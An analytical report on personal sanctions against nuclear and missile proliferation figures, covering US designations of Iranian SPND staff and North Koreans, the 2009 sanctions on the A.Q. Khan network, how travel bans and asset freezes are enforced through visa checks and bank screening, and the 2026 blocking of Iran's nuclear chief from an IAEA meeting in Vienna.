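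The US entry ban is based on section 212(f) of the Immigration and Nationality Act, which lets the president suspend the entry of any class of foreigners whose arrival he finds harmful to US interests (Congressional Research Service, *Expanded “Travel Ban” to Take Effect January 1, 2026*). Barack Obama used that power in July 2011 to issue Proclamation 8693, which suspends the entry of people under UN travel bans and people whose property the United States has blocked under emergency orders (Federal Register, 2011). The Secretary of State decides who falls under it and can make exceptions.

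The personal entry ban in the 2011 proclamation now makes little difference to Iranians, because in June 2025 Donald Trump generally suspended the entry of nationals of Iran and eleven other countries (Akin, *Restricting The Entry of Foreign Nationals to Protect the United States*, 2025). It matters more to a trader from a country whose citizens can normally visit the United States.

### The 2019 action against SPND

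The Organization of Defensive Innovation and Research, known by its Persian acronym SPND, is an Iranian defense body that Mohsen Fakhrizadeh founded in February 2011. The United States describes it as the direct successor to the Amad plan, the nuclear weapons project that Iran's leaders halted in late 2003. The State Department designated SPND in August 2014 for contributing to proliferation.

On 22 March 2019 the State and Treasury departments designated 14 people and 17 organizations linked to Iran's Organization of Defensive Innovation and Research (SPND). The Iran Primer's *U.S. Sanctions Iranians Linked to Nuclear Program* reproduces both announcements, which put SPND's staff at up to 1,500. The action therefore reached about one in a hundred of them. Some of the names came from Iran's secret archive of nuclear documents, whose contents had recently been revealed.

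Twelve of the fourteen were scientists, engineers or managers of technical work. They included Akbar Motallebizadeh, a former head of the Shahid Karimi Group, which does explosives research, and Gholam Reza Eta'ati, an applied physicist who oversaw some of SPND's most sensitive projects. The other two ran a company that bought radioisotopes and other materials abroad, one as managing director and the other as commercial manager responsible for customs. At least two of the technical staff had also helped with attempts to buy equipment.

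The State Department used the first ground, contribution to proliferation, for only one man, Reza Ebrahimi, who had headed an aerospace institute and taken part in explosives experiments for the Amad plan. The Treasury designated the other thirteen for their connections, nine for acting for SPND or one of its groups and companies and four for supporting a group. It could designate the measurement expert Mohammad Javad Safari, for instance, because he had supported a research group that belonged to SPND, without having to establish that he had worked on a weapon.

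The entry for Sa'id Borji shows the information available to a bank or visa officer. It comes from the notice OFAC (2025) used to formally publish the Treasury's part of the action, more than six years after taking it.

| Field | Borji's entry | Use or meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Name and address | BORJI, Sa'id, Tehran, Iran | Main search term; no alternative spellings |
| Birth | 1958, Abadan | Year only, so a weak check on a common name |
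| Nationality and gender | Iran, male | Narrows a search slightly |
| Passport | F20784822 (Iran) | Best means of confirming a match |
| Program tags | NPWMD and IFSR | Weapons proliferation program; Iranian Financial Sanctions Regulations |
| Additional information | Subject to secondary sanctions | Warning to banks and traders outside the United States |
| Linked to | Shahid Karimi Group | The blocked body that connects him to SPND |
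| Legal ground | Section 1(a)(iii) | Support for that group |

The press release describes Borji as an explosives and metals expert who helped SPND try to buy equipment for containing explosions. The entry contains nothing about his work.

All thirteen entries in the notice are at least usable. Six have a passport number, two have a national identity number, and the other five have a date or year of birth. On the UN's Iran list, fifteen of 43 entries have neither a passport number nor a birth date. Werner told Congress in 2006 that sanctions needed unclassified identifying details to work, and OFAC seems to have taken that seriously. But one of the six passport numbers is probably in the wrong field, since it has ten digits and no letter, like the two identity numbers.

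### A warning to young scientists

US officials said they were also addressing people not on the list. In its announcement, the State Department told Iran's "next generation of scientists" that they could do "noble work" elsewhere or join a weapons organization and risk sanctions. A senior official described the sanctions as "radioactive" in a call with reporters. According to The Algemeiner's *US Enacts ‘Radioactive’ Sanctions Against Iran’s Nuclear and Missile Programs*, the official warned young scientists that they would lose the chance to attend conferences around the world if they worked with SPND.

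This was signaling meant to deter. Such signaling suits scientists at home better than an asset freeze does, because a 25-year-old physicist may hope for a career abroad even if he has no money there. The official's claim was too broad, however. The United States can refuse entry to its own territory and make American organizers wary, but it cannot bar anyone from a conference in Vienna or Beijing. The technical staff among the fourteen were also not young; the youngest whose birth year OFAC published was 38.

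The warning works only if scientists who avoid SPND are treated better than those who join it, and US policy has since removed much of that difference. The 2025 entry suspension applies to Iranians regardless of their work. In August 2026, OFAC also suspended its general licenses for conference services and for certain academic exchanges with Iran. A young physicist who turns down a job at SPND now has fewer of the foreign opportunities that were supposed to make up for the lost salary.

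### From scientists to suppliers, 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 the State Department designated three more Iranian officials and one organization with ties to SPND. The department's *U.S. Sanctions Related to Iranian Nuclear-Related Research with Potential Military Applications* (2025) states that the aim was to "delay and degrade" SPND's ability to do weapons research. Constraining SPND's work in this way is a more ambitious goal than the 2019 goal of warning.

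The next round followed the return of UN sanctions by four days. On 1 October 2025 the United States designated 44 people and organizations involved in Iran's nuclear program and in buying for its missile and military aircraft programs, according to the State Department's *Supporting Snapback of UN Sanctions on Iran with Additional Sanctions* (2025). Five were people linked to SPND, and the State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2025) describes their work:

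- Reza Mozaffarinia, SPND's director
- Ali Fuladvand, head of its research directorate
- Mohammad Reza Ghadir Zare Zaghalchi, the new head of a group with expertise in radiation detection and neutrons
- Ali Kalvand, chief executive of DamavandTec, a cover company that tried to buy items usable in nuclear explosives
- Ali Bakouei, a university physicist who chaired the same company

The Treasury had already designated Mozaffarinia in May 2013 for acting for the defense ministry, so his assets had been subject to a US freeze for twelve years. The new decision changed the stated reason from acting for the ministry to contributing to proliferation himself, the ground the State Department used for all five. DamavandTec had also arranged trips to Russia for Iranian nuclear experts, which suggests that some program personnel need to travel, though not necessarily to countries that apply US sanctions.

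The Treasury's 2026 sanctions rounds mostly targeted a different kind of person. The table groups the people sanctioned in five rounds by their main work and omits companies and aircraft.

| Round | People | Scientists, engineers and program managers | Procurement, payments and transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2019, SPND | 14 | 12 | 2 |
| October 2025, SPND targets only | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2026, missile and drone parts and an airline | 8 | 0 | 8 |
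| July 2026, arms buying for the Revolutionary Guards | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| September 2026, buying for the defense ministry | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The first of the 2026 rounds in the table included a Tehran currency exchanger who used bank accounts in third countries to pay for carbon fiber and for servomotors of a type found in downed Shahed drones. The Treasury Department's *Economic Fury Targets Iranian Missile and UAV Procurement Networks* describes Iran as trying to rebuild its capacity to produce missiles. Three of the eight people worked for Mahan Air or its parent company, and the Treasury designated them under a counterterrorism order instead of Executive Order 13382.

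The July round was the most international. According to the Treasury Department's *Treasury Targets Global Network Procuring Weapons for Iranian Regime*, it covered an Iranian aviation executive, an Italian in Milan and two Russians at a Moscow transport company, one of whom had coordinated travel for the other and for the Iranian. In September the Treasury designated the Pakistani chairman of a defense business and an Iranian defense ministry representative in Beijing, among others, according to JNS's *US sanctions 10 individuals, entities tied to Iranian military procurement networks*.

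None of the seventeen people in these three rounds was a weapons scientist, but there were other designations in 2026. Mr. Sanctions' *State Department Press Release and Fact Sheet on today’s OFAC Iran Sanctions* (2026) reproduces an announcement from 24 August that also covered military officials and a hacking group. In November OFAC designated people in oil sales and currency exchange. Even so, the emphasis has clearly shifted toward people whom an asset freeze can hurt.

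### Designations of North Koreans

The United States has used Executive Order 13382 against North Korea since it issued the order, whose original annex listed the Korea Mining Development Trading Corporation. It began designating the program's leading figures in August 2010, when the State Department named the nuclear officials Ri Je-son and Ri Hong-sop and the trader Yun Ho-jin. The 1718 Committee had listed all three a year earlier.

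In March 2013, after North Korea's third nuclear test, the United States designated several of the men in charge of weapons production, including Paek Se-bong, chairman of the committee that ran the arms industry, and Pak To-chun, the party secretary for munitions. In December 2017 the Treasury added Kim Jong-sik and Ri Pyong-chol, two leaders of the missile program whom the Security Council had listed days before. It used a 2015 order that allows it to designate any official of North Korea's government or ruling party, so it needed no finding about missiles.

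In January 2022 the Treasury designated five North Koreans in Russia and China who obtained goods for the weapons programs. China and Russia then held up the UN listing of the same five people.

Washington also uses a milder penalty that does not freeze assets. In July 2026, the State Department penalized 13 people and 9 organizations from seven places under a nonproliferation law covering Iran, North Korea and Syria, according to *Запрет на госзакупки*, a report by the Kyrgyz news agency 24.KG. The measures last two years and cut the targets off from US government contracts, aid and export licenses.

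### How the EU and Britain restored their lists

The European Union and Britain have designated Iranians under their own laws since well before snapback. When some UN restrictions on Iran expired in October 2023, both kept the affected people under asset freezes and travel bans, so some names did not need to be relisted in 2025. The UN sanctions returned on 28 September 2025, European time. The next day, the EU Council restored the UN listings and the EU's own earlier measures, including travel bans, asset freezes and limits on oil trade and banking, and Britain announced 71 designations of people and organizations. An EU designation needs the agreement of all 27 member governments, whereas a British minister can decide alone if there are reasonable grounds to suspect involvement.

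### How the national and UN routes differ

The United States usually designates people faster than the Security Council, mainly because it needs nobody else's consent. When the Council's members agreed, it sometimes acted first. It listed Fakhrizadeh in March 2007, and the United States did not designate him until July 2008. When the Council was slow or divided, its listings lagged behind US designations. Paek and Pak were under US sanctions for four years before the Council listed them in June 2017, and the five procurement agents the United States designated in January 2022 are still not on the UN list.

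An American designation requires agreement only among departments that answer to the same president, which makes it easy to add a newly promoted official such as Zaghalchi. However, no other country has to accept the finding, and the evidence may be no more public than the evidence for a UN listing.

Every UN member state has to apply a UN listing, whether or not its banks use dollars. Secondary sanctions extend a US designation only to foreigners who value American business, so they have much less effect on a small Chinese bank that deals only in yuan. They also don't require other countries to refuse entry to the designated person. When the State Department designated Mozaffarinia again in October 2025, he was not on the UN list, so no UN rule prevented him from flying to Moscow or Beijing.

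## The 2009 sanctions on the A.Q. Khan network

On 12 January 2009, eight days before George W. Bush left office, the State Department announced sanctions on Khan, twelve associates and three companies. The network had stopped trading about five years earlier, and several governments had already detained or tried its leading members. Personal sanctions would probably have hurt the associates badly while the network was active, because most of them were businessmen and engineers who worked across borders.

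### How the network worked and how it ended

Khan supplied the centrifuge designs and knew what a customer would need to build an enrichment plant. Buhary Seyed Abu Tahir, a Sri Lankan broker in Dubai, placed the orders and handled payments. Workshops in several countries made separate parts of the plant. A subsidiary of the Malaysian group Scomi machined centrifuge components, two Turkish companies supplied electrical equipment, and Tradefin Engineering in South Africa built the piping that feeds uranium gas into the centrifuges and draws it off.

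Engineers in Europe and South Africa connected the designs to the workshops. Export Law Blog's *OFAC Designates Members of A.Q. Khan's Proliferation Network* (2009) summarizes a journalist's interview with one of them, Daniel Geiges, a Swiss engineer in South Africa, about his part. Geiges's boss, the German Gerhard Wisser, passed him an order for pipework and autoclaves (heated pressure vessels). Wisser said the blueprints came from Gotthard Lerch, a German specialist in vacuum equipment. According to German prosecutors, Lerch supplied Libya with equipment for $20 million and kept about half as profit.

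The Khan network's customers could buy almost everything they needed from it. The State Department's *Designation of A.Q. Khan and Associates for Proliferation Activities* (2009) states that Iran and Libya received centrifuge designs, components and some complete machines, and that Libya also received designs for a nuclear weapon. Pakistan's former president, Pervez Musharraf, acknowledged that North Korea had received about two dozen centrifuges.

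The trade collapsed within a few months. In October 2003 German and Italian authorities diverted the *BBC China*, a ship carrying Malaysian-made centrifuge parts to Libya. In December Libya renounced its weapons program and then gave investigators equipment and documents that identified its suppliers. Khan confessed on Pakistani television on 4 February 2004. Musharraf pardoned him at once but put him under house arrest. Khan later retracted the confession, saying he had made it under pressure.

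### Who was sanctioned under which law

The State Department's official notice, *Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2009), applies two acts of Congress and two presidential orders to the sixteen names in different combinations. The table also gives the conditions for ending each measure. The State Department sent these conditions to its embassy in Islamabad in a cable that later leaked, *Pre-Notification of Sanctions* (2009).

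| Authority | Measure | Names | When it can end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Proliferation Prevention Act | No US government purchases from the person | 12 | After at least 12 months, if the person has stopped and gives reliable assurances |
| Export-Import Bank Act | No official credit, guarantee or insurance for US exports to the person | 15 | When the government certifies to Congress that the person has stopped and that steps prevent a repeat, or when the responsible government has taken certain corrective action |
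| Executive Order 12938 | No US government purchases, no US aid, no imports from the person | 16 | After two years, or earlier on reliable evidence that the person has stopped |
| Executive Order 13382 | Property blocked | 10 | When circumstances no longer warrant it |

Both acts require the person to have acted knowingly. The first covers a person who materially contributed, through an export, to an effort to acquire a nuclear explosive or weapons-usable material outside international safeguards. The second covers a person who aided or abetted such an effort by a state without nuclear weapons. The two executive orders require only a material contribution or the risk of one, and they also cover attempts.

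The next table shows which authorities the department used against whom.

| Who | Proliferation Prevention Act | Export-Import Bank Act | Order 12938 | Order 13382 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and the scientist Muhammad Farooq (Pakistan); Tahir (Sri Lanka); Peter Griffin and his son Paul (Britain); Selim Alguadis and Kursad Zafer Cire (Turkey) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Muhammad Nasim ud Din (Pakistan); Shamsul Bahrin bin Rukiban and Shah Hakim Shahnazim Zain (Malaysia) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
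| Lerch and Wisser (Germany); Geiges (Switzerland) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EKA and ETI (Turkish companies) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tradefin (South African company) | No | No | Yes | No |

Officials declined to explain the gaps. One probably exists because the Proliferation Prevention Act requires an export. Wisser and Geiges had worked on the piping system, which South African police seized at Tradefin's works in September 2004, before anyone could ship it. This explanation fits Lerch less well, because he had allegedly sent the drawings from Europe.

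It is harder to explain why three men are missing from the blocked-property list. OFAC's *Nonproliferation (NPWMD) designations & additional WMD Import ban listings* (2009) gives only a name and a country for ud Din, Rukiban and Zain. It gives a date of birth for all ten men whose property the order blocked, and a passport number for nine of them. The department may have lacked the details that banks need to identify the other three. But Zain was the chief executive of Scomi, a company listed on the Malaysian stock exchange, so officials could surely have found his date of birth.

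The ten entries are much better than most of those on the UN's Iran list, probably because these men traveled and traded abroad. The entries still have flaws. OFAC listed Alguadis as British, while the State Department's notice listed him as Turkish, and both of Tahir's passports had expired by the end of 2006.

### What each measure took from each kind of person

The ban on government purchases affects only those with something to sell to the US government. It might have caused the two Turkish manufacturers to lose a contract. Khan was 72 and under house arrest, and he had been a public employee for most of his career, so the ban did not affect him.

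The ban on export credit affects people who buy from the United States, because the Export-Import Bank, a government agency, guarantees or insures loans that let foreign customers pay for American goods. Without that support, a factory owner who wanted American machine tools might have had to pay more for credit. The ban could have mattered to Zain if it had covered his company, Scomi, but the department named him personally and left the company off the list.

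The import ban probably had the most practical effect of the milder measures. It closed the American market to anything EKA, ETI or Tradefin produced, but it lasted only two years and had little effect on a retired engineer.

Blocking property was the only measure that could disrupt an individual's private life, because it put the ten men on the SDN List, which foreign banks use in their screening software. While the network was active, this would have been a serious obstacle for a broker like Tahir, who moved money between Dubai, Asia and Europe. The department prepared its officials to say that the order would let the United States "seize" assets, which overstates what a freeze does.

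The department did not name the three companies under the order, but the 50% ownership rule may still have covered EKA, which AFP's *US sanctions against Khan, nuclear aides* describes as Alguadis's firm. The sanctions barred the ten men on the SDN List from doing business with private American companies. The other six people and companies faced only a ban on imports from them, although AFP reported that the business ban applied to all sixteen.

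None of the four authorities barred anyone from entering the United States. The ten men were not banned from entry until President Obama's proclamation of July 2011. The Security Council never listed members of the network, so the UN did not require banks in Istanbul or Kuala Lumpur to freeze their accounts.

### Why it took five years

The State Department imposed the sanctions four years and eleven months after Khan's confession, and it expected questions about the delay. *Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2009), a leaked department cable with the same title as the notice, contains the answers that officials prepared for the press. They said that the case was complex and involved many people and a great deal of information, that other countries' investigations and trials kept producing evidence, and that Washington wanted to sanction the whole group at once.

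The dates partly support this explanation. South African courts sentenced Wisser in September 2007 and Geiges in February 2008, and a German court convicted Lerch in October 2008, three months before the announcement. The explanation fits Khan less well. He had confessed on television in 2004, Pakistan had pardoned him, and no pending trial could add to the evidence. None of the four authorities required the department to wait for the others before acting against him.

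The choice of law explains little of the delay. Executive Order 13382 was not available in 2004 because Bush did not issue it until June 2005, but the other three authorities dated from the 1990s or earlier. The two acts make penalties mandatory once officials determine that someone has met the criteria, but officials could decide how long to take over that determination.

Pakistan was probably a larger reason for caution. In October 2001 Bush had waived the nuclear sanctions on Pakistan, whose help he needed in Afghanistan. By law, the waiver would end if Pakistan gave a weapon design to a state without nuclear weapons. Khan had given one to Libya, so a formal finding against him raised the question of whether his government had been involved. If it had, all the sanctions of the 1990s would have returned.

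Washington concluded that Pakistan's government was not involved. In the cable, officials told the embassy in Islamabad to pass this on, along with a warning that Pakistan could face much more severe penalties if contrary information appeared. The finding seems to have relied in part on Pakistan's word. The prepared answer for journalists was that Pakistan had given assurances and that the United States had "no information to refute this". American investigators had never questioned Khan directly, and officials maintained that they did not need to.

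A reader who gave his name as Tony Gonzalez claimed in a comment on Export Law Blog's article that the State Department and the White House had passed the matter back and forth for over two years because it was politically awkward. He offered no evidence, and a blog comment is a weak source. The claim fits the timing, though, since the administration announced the sanctions when it no longer had to manage the consequences. The Indo-Asian News Service's *US Sanctions A.Q. Khan Network* (2009) reports that Howard Berman, the Democratic chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called the sanctions "belated" but welcome.

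### Arrests, detention and trials

Police and security services had reached many of the same people years earlier.

| Person | What the authorities did | Result | US sanctions in 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan | Pakistan: house arrest from February 2004 | Pardon and no trial; five years' confinement | All four authorities |
| Tahir | Malaysia: detention without trial from May 2004 | Release in June 2008 after four years | All four |
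| Wisser | South Africa: arrest in September 2004 | 18-year suspended sentence, September 2007 | Three |
| Geiges | South Africa: arrest in September 2004 | 13-year suspended sentence, February 2008 | Three |
| Lerch | Switzerland: arrest in November 2004, then extradition to Germany | Five and a half years, October 2008; no further prison because of time already spent in custody | Three |
| Urs Tinner | Germany: arrest in October 2004, then extradition to Switzerland | More than four years in custody; 50-month sentence in 2012 | None |
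| Marco Tinner | Switzerland: arrest in September 2005 | More than three years in custody; 41-month sentence in 2012 | None |
| Peter Griffin | Britain: arrest for questioning in 2005 | No charge by January 2009 | All four |

Export Law Blog dates Lerch's conviction to the summer of 2006, but the court in Mannheim halted that trial without a verdict. He was convicted in a second trial, in Stuttgart.

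The sentences were light for what Berman called the worst nuclear proliferation in history. Wisser and Geiges avoided prison terms, and the two Tinner brothers, Swiss engineers, did not return to prison after their convictions because they had already spent so long in custody. Most of these men's time in detention came before any verdict, and Khan and Tahir were detained without a trial. Detention served the state's purpose by quickly cutting the men off from customers and suppliers, but Tahir had even less protection than a criminal defendant because Malaysia held him under an internal security law that required no charge.

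Prosecutors also had to prove guilt, but the equipment, witnesses and documents were in different countries, and much of the best evidence came from intelligence services that did not want to reveal it in court. Switzerland's government destroyed many of the documents in the Tinner case. Officials in Washington prepared to answer "no comment" if asked whether the United States had requested the destruction.

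Sanctions required much less evidence. Peter Griffin, a retired British businessman living in France, had testified for the prosecution at Lerch's trial, and no prosecutor had charged him. The department nevertheless found that he had knowingly helped a nuclear weapons effort and applied all four authorities. Export Law Blog reports his claim that Tahir had framed him by forging papers about supplies to Libya. The sanctions may have reached a guilty man whom the courts had missed, or an innocent one who had no hearing beforehand at which to show that the papers were forged. The notice contains no evidence about him, so an outsider cannot tell which is true.

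The Tinners, by contrast, had clearly belonged to the network and spent years in custody, but received no American sanctions. Officials expected reporters to ask whether that was because the family had spied for the United States, and again planned not to comment. The family had worked with the CIA. The department also left out Henk Slebos, a Dutch supplier of Khan's, and companies in the United Arab Emirates, saying only that it had not sanctioned companies that had closed. So neither inclusion on the 2009 list nor omission from it reliably shows whether someone had been in the network.

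### Which measures stopped the trade

The 2009 sanctions could not have caused the network's collapse, which happened years earlier. The interception of the *BBC China* stopped a delivery, and Libya's decision to give up its nuclear weapons program removed the network's largest remaining customer and exposed its suppliers. Pakistan then confined Khan, Malaysia detained the broker, and South African, German and Swiss authorities arrested the engineers. By the end of 2004, the network had lost its source of designs, its coordinator and its main workshops. Six months later, Bush signed the order that allowed the asset freezes.

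The department said in its prepared answers that most of the key people had gone out of business, were in jail or were facing prosecution. It credited eight governments with helping to investigate and close the network.

Sanctions might have done more if they had come earlier. American and British intelligence services had been following the network for several years before 2003. Freezing Tahir's accounts in 2001, for example, could have delayed payments to workshops that expected to be paid promptly. But he would also have learned that someone was watching him, and he could have moved to new companies and banks. The intelligence services chose to keep collecting information, which later helped them find the ship, but Libya continued to receive equipment in the meantime.

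Sanctions had come close to Khan once before, in March 2003, when the United States penalized Khan Research Laboratories, the institute he had led until 2001, over missile dealings with North Korea. Seven months later the centrifuge parts were on their way to Libya. This is a poor test of whether sanctions could have stopped the network, because the penalty concerned a different deal and banned American contracts and trade, which the broker in Dubai did not depend on.

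### Prevention and warning after the fact

The State Department said in its announcement that the sanctions were meant to help prevent further proliferation by the sixteen, to warn others, and to show the department's commitment to using every available tool. It also said it believed the network was no longer operating. It added in the cable to embassies that the sanctions did "not reflect recent proliferation activity".

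These statements are compatible if prevention meant stopping individuals from starting again. Officials said they worried that members might return to the trade once they left jail or the authorities stopped watching them closely. By January 2009, Tahir had been free for seven months and Lerch for three, and neither Wisser nor Geiges was in prison. An asset freeze is easy to maintain and has no fixed end, so it could partly replace detention.

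How much the sanctions prevented depends on which men were likely to return to the trade. Five of the ten men with blocked property were 66 or older, and Geiges was gravely ill with cancer. The case for a freeze was probably strongest for Tahir, who was 49, had contacts in several countries and had experience arranging payments. The same argument could support freezes on Paul Griffin and Cire, who were in their forties. Nobody has published evidence that any of the ten tried to resume the trade and failed because of the sanctions.

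Officials were not entirely consistent about the threat. One told AFP that Washington had been concerned that parts of the network could still be active. Capital FM's *Obama must up fight against nuclear trade* (2009) cites outside experts who said it might be. If it was, prevention was a better reason for the sanctions than the official statement suggested, but waiting five years is harder to defend.

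The sanctions were a weak warning to other suppliers. They showed that penalties might come five years after exposure, long after the money had changed hands. Losing access to US government contracts would hardly deter a supplier who could make $10 million from one customer. The asset freeze was a more serious threat, but it could catch only money still within reach of American law or of a cautious foreign bank. Trials and years in custody, which were already public, gave a clearer warning.

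Geiges's explanation of why he went along suggests another limit of sanctions. He told the journalist that he was three years from retirement and expected to lose his job and part of his pension if he reported the order. He also feared looking foolish if the project turned out to be legal. A sanction that might follow years later would probably not have outweighed a loss he saw as certain and immediate, but protection for his job and pension might have changed his decision.

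Officials also argued that sanctions would expose those involved. But AFP noted that the press had been naming most of them for years, and the department said in its answers that the transfers had long been public. The announcement was more informative as a signal to Pakistan. Khan had been trying to clear his name in the courts, and the newspaper Dawn took the sanctions to mean that his efforts had not impressed Washington. Pakistan's prime minister, Yousuf Raza Gilani, replied that Khan was "a closed chapter" and that the sanctions were not against the state.

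In the week the United States announced the sanctions, its diplomats praised Pakistan's decision to continue restricting Khan's movements. But on 6 February 2009, 25 days after the announcement, the Islamabad High Court declared him a free citizen. Pakistan's security services continued to guard him and control his travel, which probably did more to keep him from foreign customers than the asset freeze did.

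Such sanctions were also routine by then. Arms Control Today's *Bush Imposes Final Proliferation Sanctions* counts the Khan measures among the last of nearly 300 penalties imposed over unconventional weapons and missiles in Bush's eight years. Two of the acts made sanctions mandatory, and officials described the review to Pakistan as "automatic", so the department may have acted largely because the law required it and come up with the aims afterwards.

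The two-year measures under Executive Order 12938 expired in January 2011, but the others had no end date. Tahir asked the State Department to lift his, and it did so in December 2019, according to its *Consideration of Buhary Seyed Abu (BSA) Tahir's Request To Terminate Sanctions* (2019). This freed the man best qualified to rebuild the network from American sanctions after nearly eleven years. Khan died in October 2021, but OpenSanctions, a database of sanctions lists, still had his name in its US government data in April 2026.

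## Enforcing a travel ban and an asset freeze

A travel ban or an asset freeze takes effect only when someone checks a name against a list. This is usually a consular officer, airline employee or border guard for a travel ban, and a bank's compliance staff for a freeze. None of them work for the United Nations, and the Security Council cannot fine a bank or post an officer at an airport, so enforcement depends on the laws of the state where the check takes place and on whether its government wants to apply them.

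### From the list to the border

Suppose a manager on the UN's Iran list wants to visit a trade fair in Germany. He has to apply for a visa, and the consular officer searches the Schengen Information System, a database that most European countries share for border control. It includes people under UN and EU travel bans. If his name comes up, the officer can compare the birth date and employer on his application with the entry on the list, ask for more documents and consult the foreign ministry. The visa application is the best point to stop him because the officer has time to make these checks.

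Airline staff mainly look for a valid passport and visa, since many countries fine airlines that bring in passengers without them. The airline also sends each passenger's name, date of birth and passport number to the destination country's government. Some governments check these details against their lists before departure and can tell the airline not to let someone board. Others check while the plane is in the air, or not at all. The border guard is the last check and has perhaps a minute for each passenger. If the guard finds a match, the traveler is normally sent back on the next available flight.

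These checks all work badly when a list entry has few identifying details. For the fifteen people on the Iran list whose entries have neither a passport number nor a date of birth, a passport scanner can compare only the name. A consular officer can get around this by asking an applicant where he works.

Diplomatic passports can remove the consular check, because many governments let holders of each other's diplomatic passports enter without a visa. A UN travel ban still requires the state to refuse entry to a listed person with such a passport. But a border guard facing an official delegation will probably call the foreign ministry before sending anyone home, and the ministry may want to avoid a dispute. Hamid-Reza Mohajerani, the Esfahan production manager, received his diplomatic passport after his listing, and North Korean trading representatives have often traveled on diplomatic or service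 passports.

The largest gap is political, because China and Russia do not consider themselves bound by the Iran sanctions. A person on the Iran list can probably fly from Tehran to Moscow or Beijing without being turned back. If his foreign business is in those two countries, the ban affects him very little.

### From the list to a bank account

Banks apply a freeze using screening software loaded with the UN list and the national lists. The software compares these lists with the names of all the bank's customers whenever a list changes, and it checks the sender and recipient of each international payment before the money moves. When a name is similar enough to a listed one, the software holds the payment or flags the account, and an employee compares the birth date, nationality and passport number. If these match, the bank blocks the money and reports it to the national authority, which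 in the United States it must do within ten business days.

The difficult part is deciding what counts as similar enough. One common method counts the letters that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one name into the other:

similarity = 1 − (number of changes ÷ length of the longer name)

Mohammad Eslami, the head of the AEOI, is on the UN list. Changing his name to "Mohamed Islami", a plausible spelling of the same name, takes three edits in fifteen characters, so the two are 80% similar. "Mohammad Aslani", which has a different surname, takes only two edits and scores 87%. A bank that examines everything above 85% would therefore stop Mr. Aslani's payment and miss the one under "Mohamed Islami". Lowering the threshold to 80% could catch both, but it would also stop many more customers with no connection to Iran's nuclear program. Commercial programs reduce the problem,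 but don't eliminate it, by also comparing how names sound and which spellings are common.

When an alert concerns an entry that has no birth date or passport number, the employee cannot tell whether the customer is the listed person. The bank must then either freeze the money of someone who may not be on the list or ignore a possible match. Many banks avoid this choice by turning away all Iranian customers, which blocks a dentist who shares a listed engineer's surname along with the engineer.

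Name screening also misses money that a listed person holds through someone else. A bank can freeze the account of a company he owns only if it knows that he owns it. A payment from a trading company in Dubai shows the company's name but usually not its owner's, and a payment through an exchange house may show only the exchange house's name. Program personnel who are paid and bank at home do not need such methods. A bank in Frankfurt may have no account belonging to the construction manager at Natanz, however well it screens.

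### How much money states have frozen

There is little public data on how much money belonging to individuals on the two UN lists has been frozen. Governments that publish totals usually give one figure for a whole sanctions program, combining people, companies and banks.

Requests to release money provide some indirect evidence that banks hold frozen Iranian money, because nobody needs permission to use money that is not frozen. The 1737 Committee had received nine such requests by March 2026, according to Security Council Report (2026), and four more by early June. But the published accounts of the requests give no names or amounts, and some of the money may belong to companies on the list rather than to people.

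In the best-known freeze of North Korean money, Macau's authorities blocked roughly $25 million at Banco Delta Asia in 2005, after the US Treasury named the bank as a money-laundering concern. Macau released the money in 2007. The case shows that North Korean companies and officials had money abroad that a government could reach. The figure does not measure what personal sanctions have frozen, because the freeze applied whether or not the account holders were on a sanctions list.

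### How Iran's nuclear chief lost his visa

Eslami has run the AEOI since 2021. The Council listed him in March 2008, when he headed a defense training institute, and snapback put him under the travel ban again in September 2025. A year later he was due to speak at the IAEA's General Conference, the annual meeting of its member states in Vienna.

Austria, as the host country, asked the 1737 Committee to exempt Eslami from the ban. The United States objected and the request failed, and an official told the Associated Press before the conference that the committee had not granted the waiver. Iran's state news agency nevertheless reported on Saturday 12 September that Eslami had left Tehran for Vienna, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran’s nuclear chief not expected to attend IAEA General Conference, official says*. Khaleej Times' *US blocks Iran nuclear chief from IAEA meeting in Vienna*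 (2026) reports that Iranian state television later said he and his delegation had taken a regular flight and "were blocked on the way".

Accounts differ slightly on whether Austria revoked the visa or never issued it. Murphy's *Iran protests as US prevents its nuclear chief attending IAEA meeting* (2026) reports that Iran told the conference Austria had granted the visa and then revoked it. In ABC News' *Iran denounces Austria for blocking its nuclear chief from a meeting* (2026), Iranian officials condemn a refusal to issue one. A revocation is more likely, because an Austrian representative also spoke of having to withdraw the visa, according to ABC Color's *EEUU impide que el vicepresidente de Irán acuda a la Conferencia General* (2026). Austria may have issued it expecting the committee to agree.

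### Why one objection was enough

The committee's consensus rule covers travel exemptions as well as new names, so any one of its fifteen members can block an exemption. The US ambassador in Vienna, Preston Wells Griffith, said the American objection led to the refusal of Austria's request "per the rules of the UN sanctions committee", according to The Times of Israel's *US pressures Austria to withdraw visa for Iran nuclear chief* (2026). The Austrian foreign ministry likewise blamed a "lack of consensus".

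One ground for an exemption is that the trip would further the aims of the 2010 resolution, but a member can object without showing that the trip fails this test. Eslami's trip arguably passed it. IAEA inspectors had been shut out of the bombed nuclear sites since June 2025 and could not verify Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium. Iran's news agency said he planned to attend the conference and meet representatives of various countries, so he could have discussed inspections there.

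Griffith argued the opposite, saying that Iran would have used the conference for propaganda while avoiding real cooperation, and that Washington could not let a listed official travel "without any meaningful cooperation on nuclear safeguards". This treats the visa as a reward for admitting inspectors. But according to Sputnik's *G7 Countries Call on Iran to Resume Cooperation With IAEA* (2026), Iran reserves all decisions on cooperation with the agency for its Supreme National Security Council. Eslami could not have opened the sites to get his visa back, so the pressure on him could work only if the leaders above him cared enough about his trip.

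Iran lost little in practice. Austria kept out one member of the delegation, and Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, used part of his speech to the conference to condemn the exclusion.

### The host country's duties

Najafi argued that Austria had broken its agreement with the IAEA, which obliges it as host to let delegates attend the agency's meetings, and that nothing could justify this. Russia's ambassador in Vienna, Mikhail Ulyanov, said Austria had "grossly violated" its obligations and accused Western countries of using visas to settle scores. Iran's foreign ministry said the United States had clearly applied pressure, but that this did not excuse Austria. Behrouz Kamalvandi, a senior official at Iran's nuclear agency, warned that the case set a precedent that would affect everybody.

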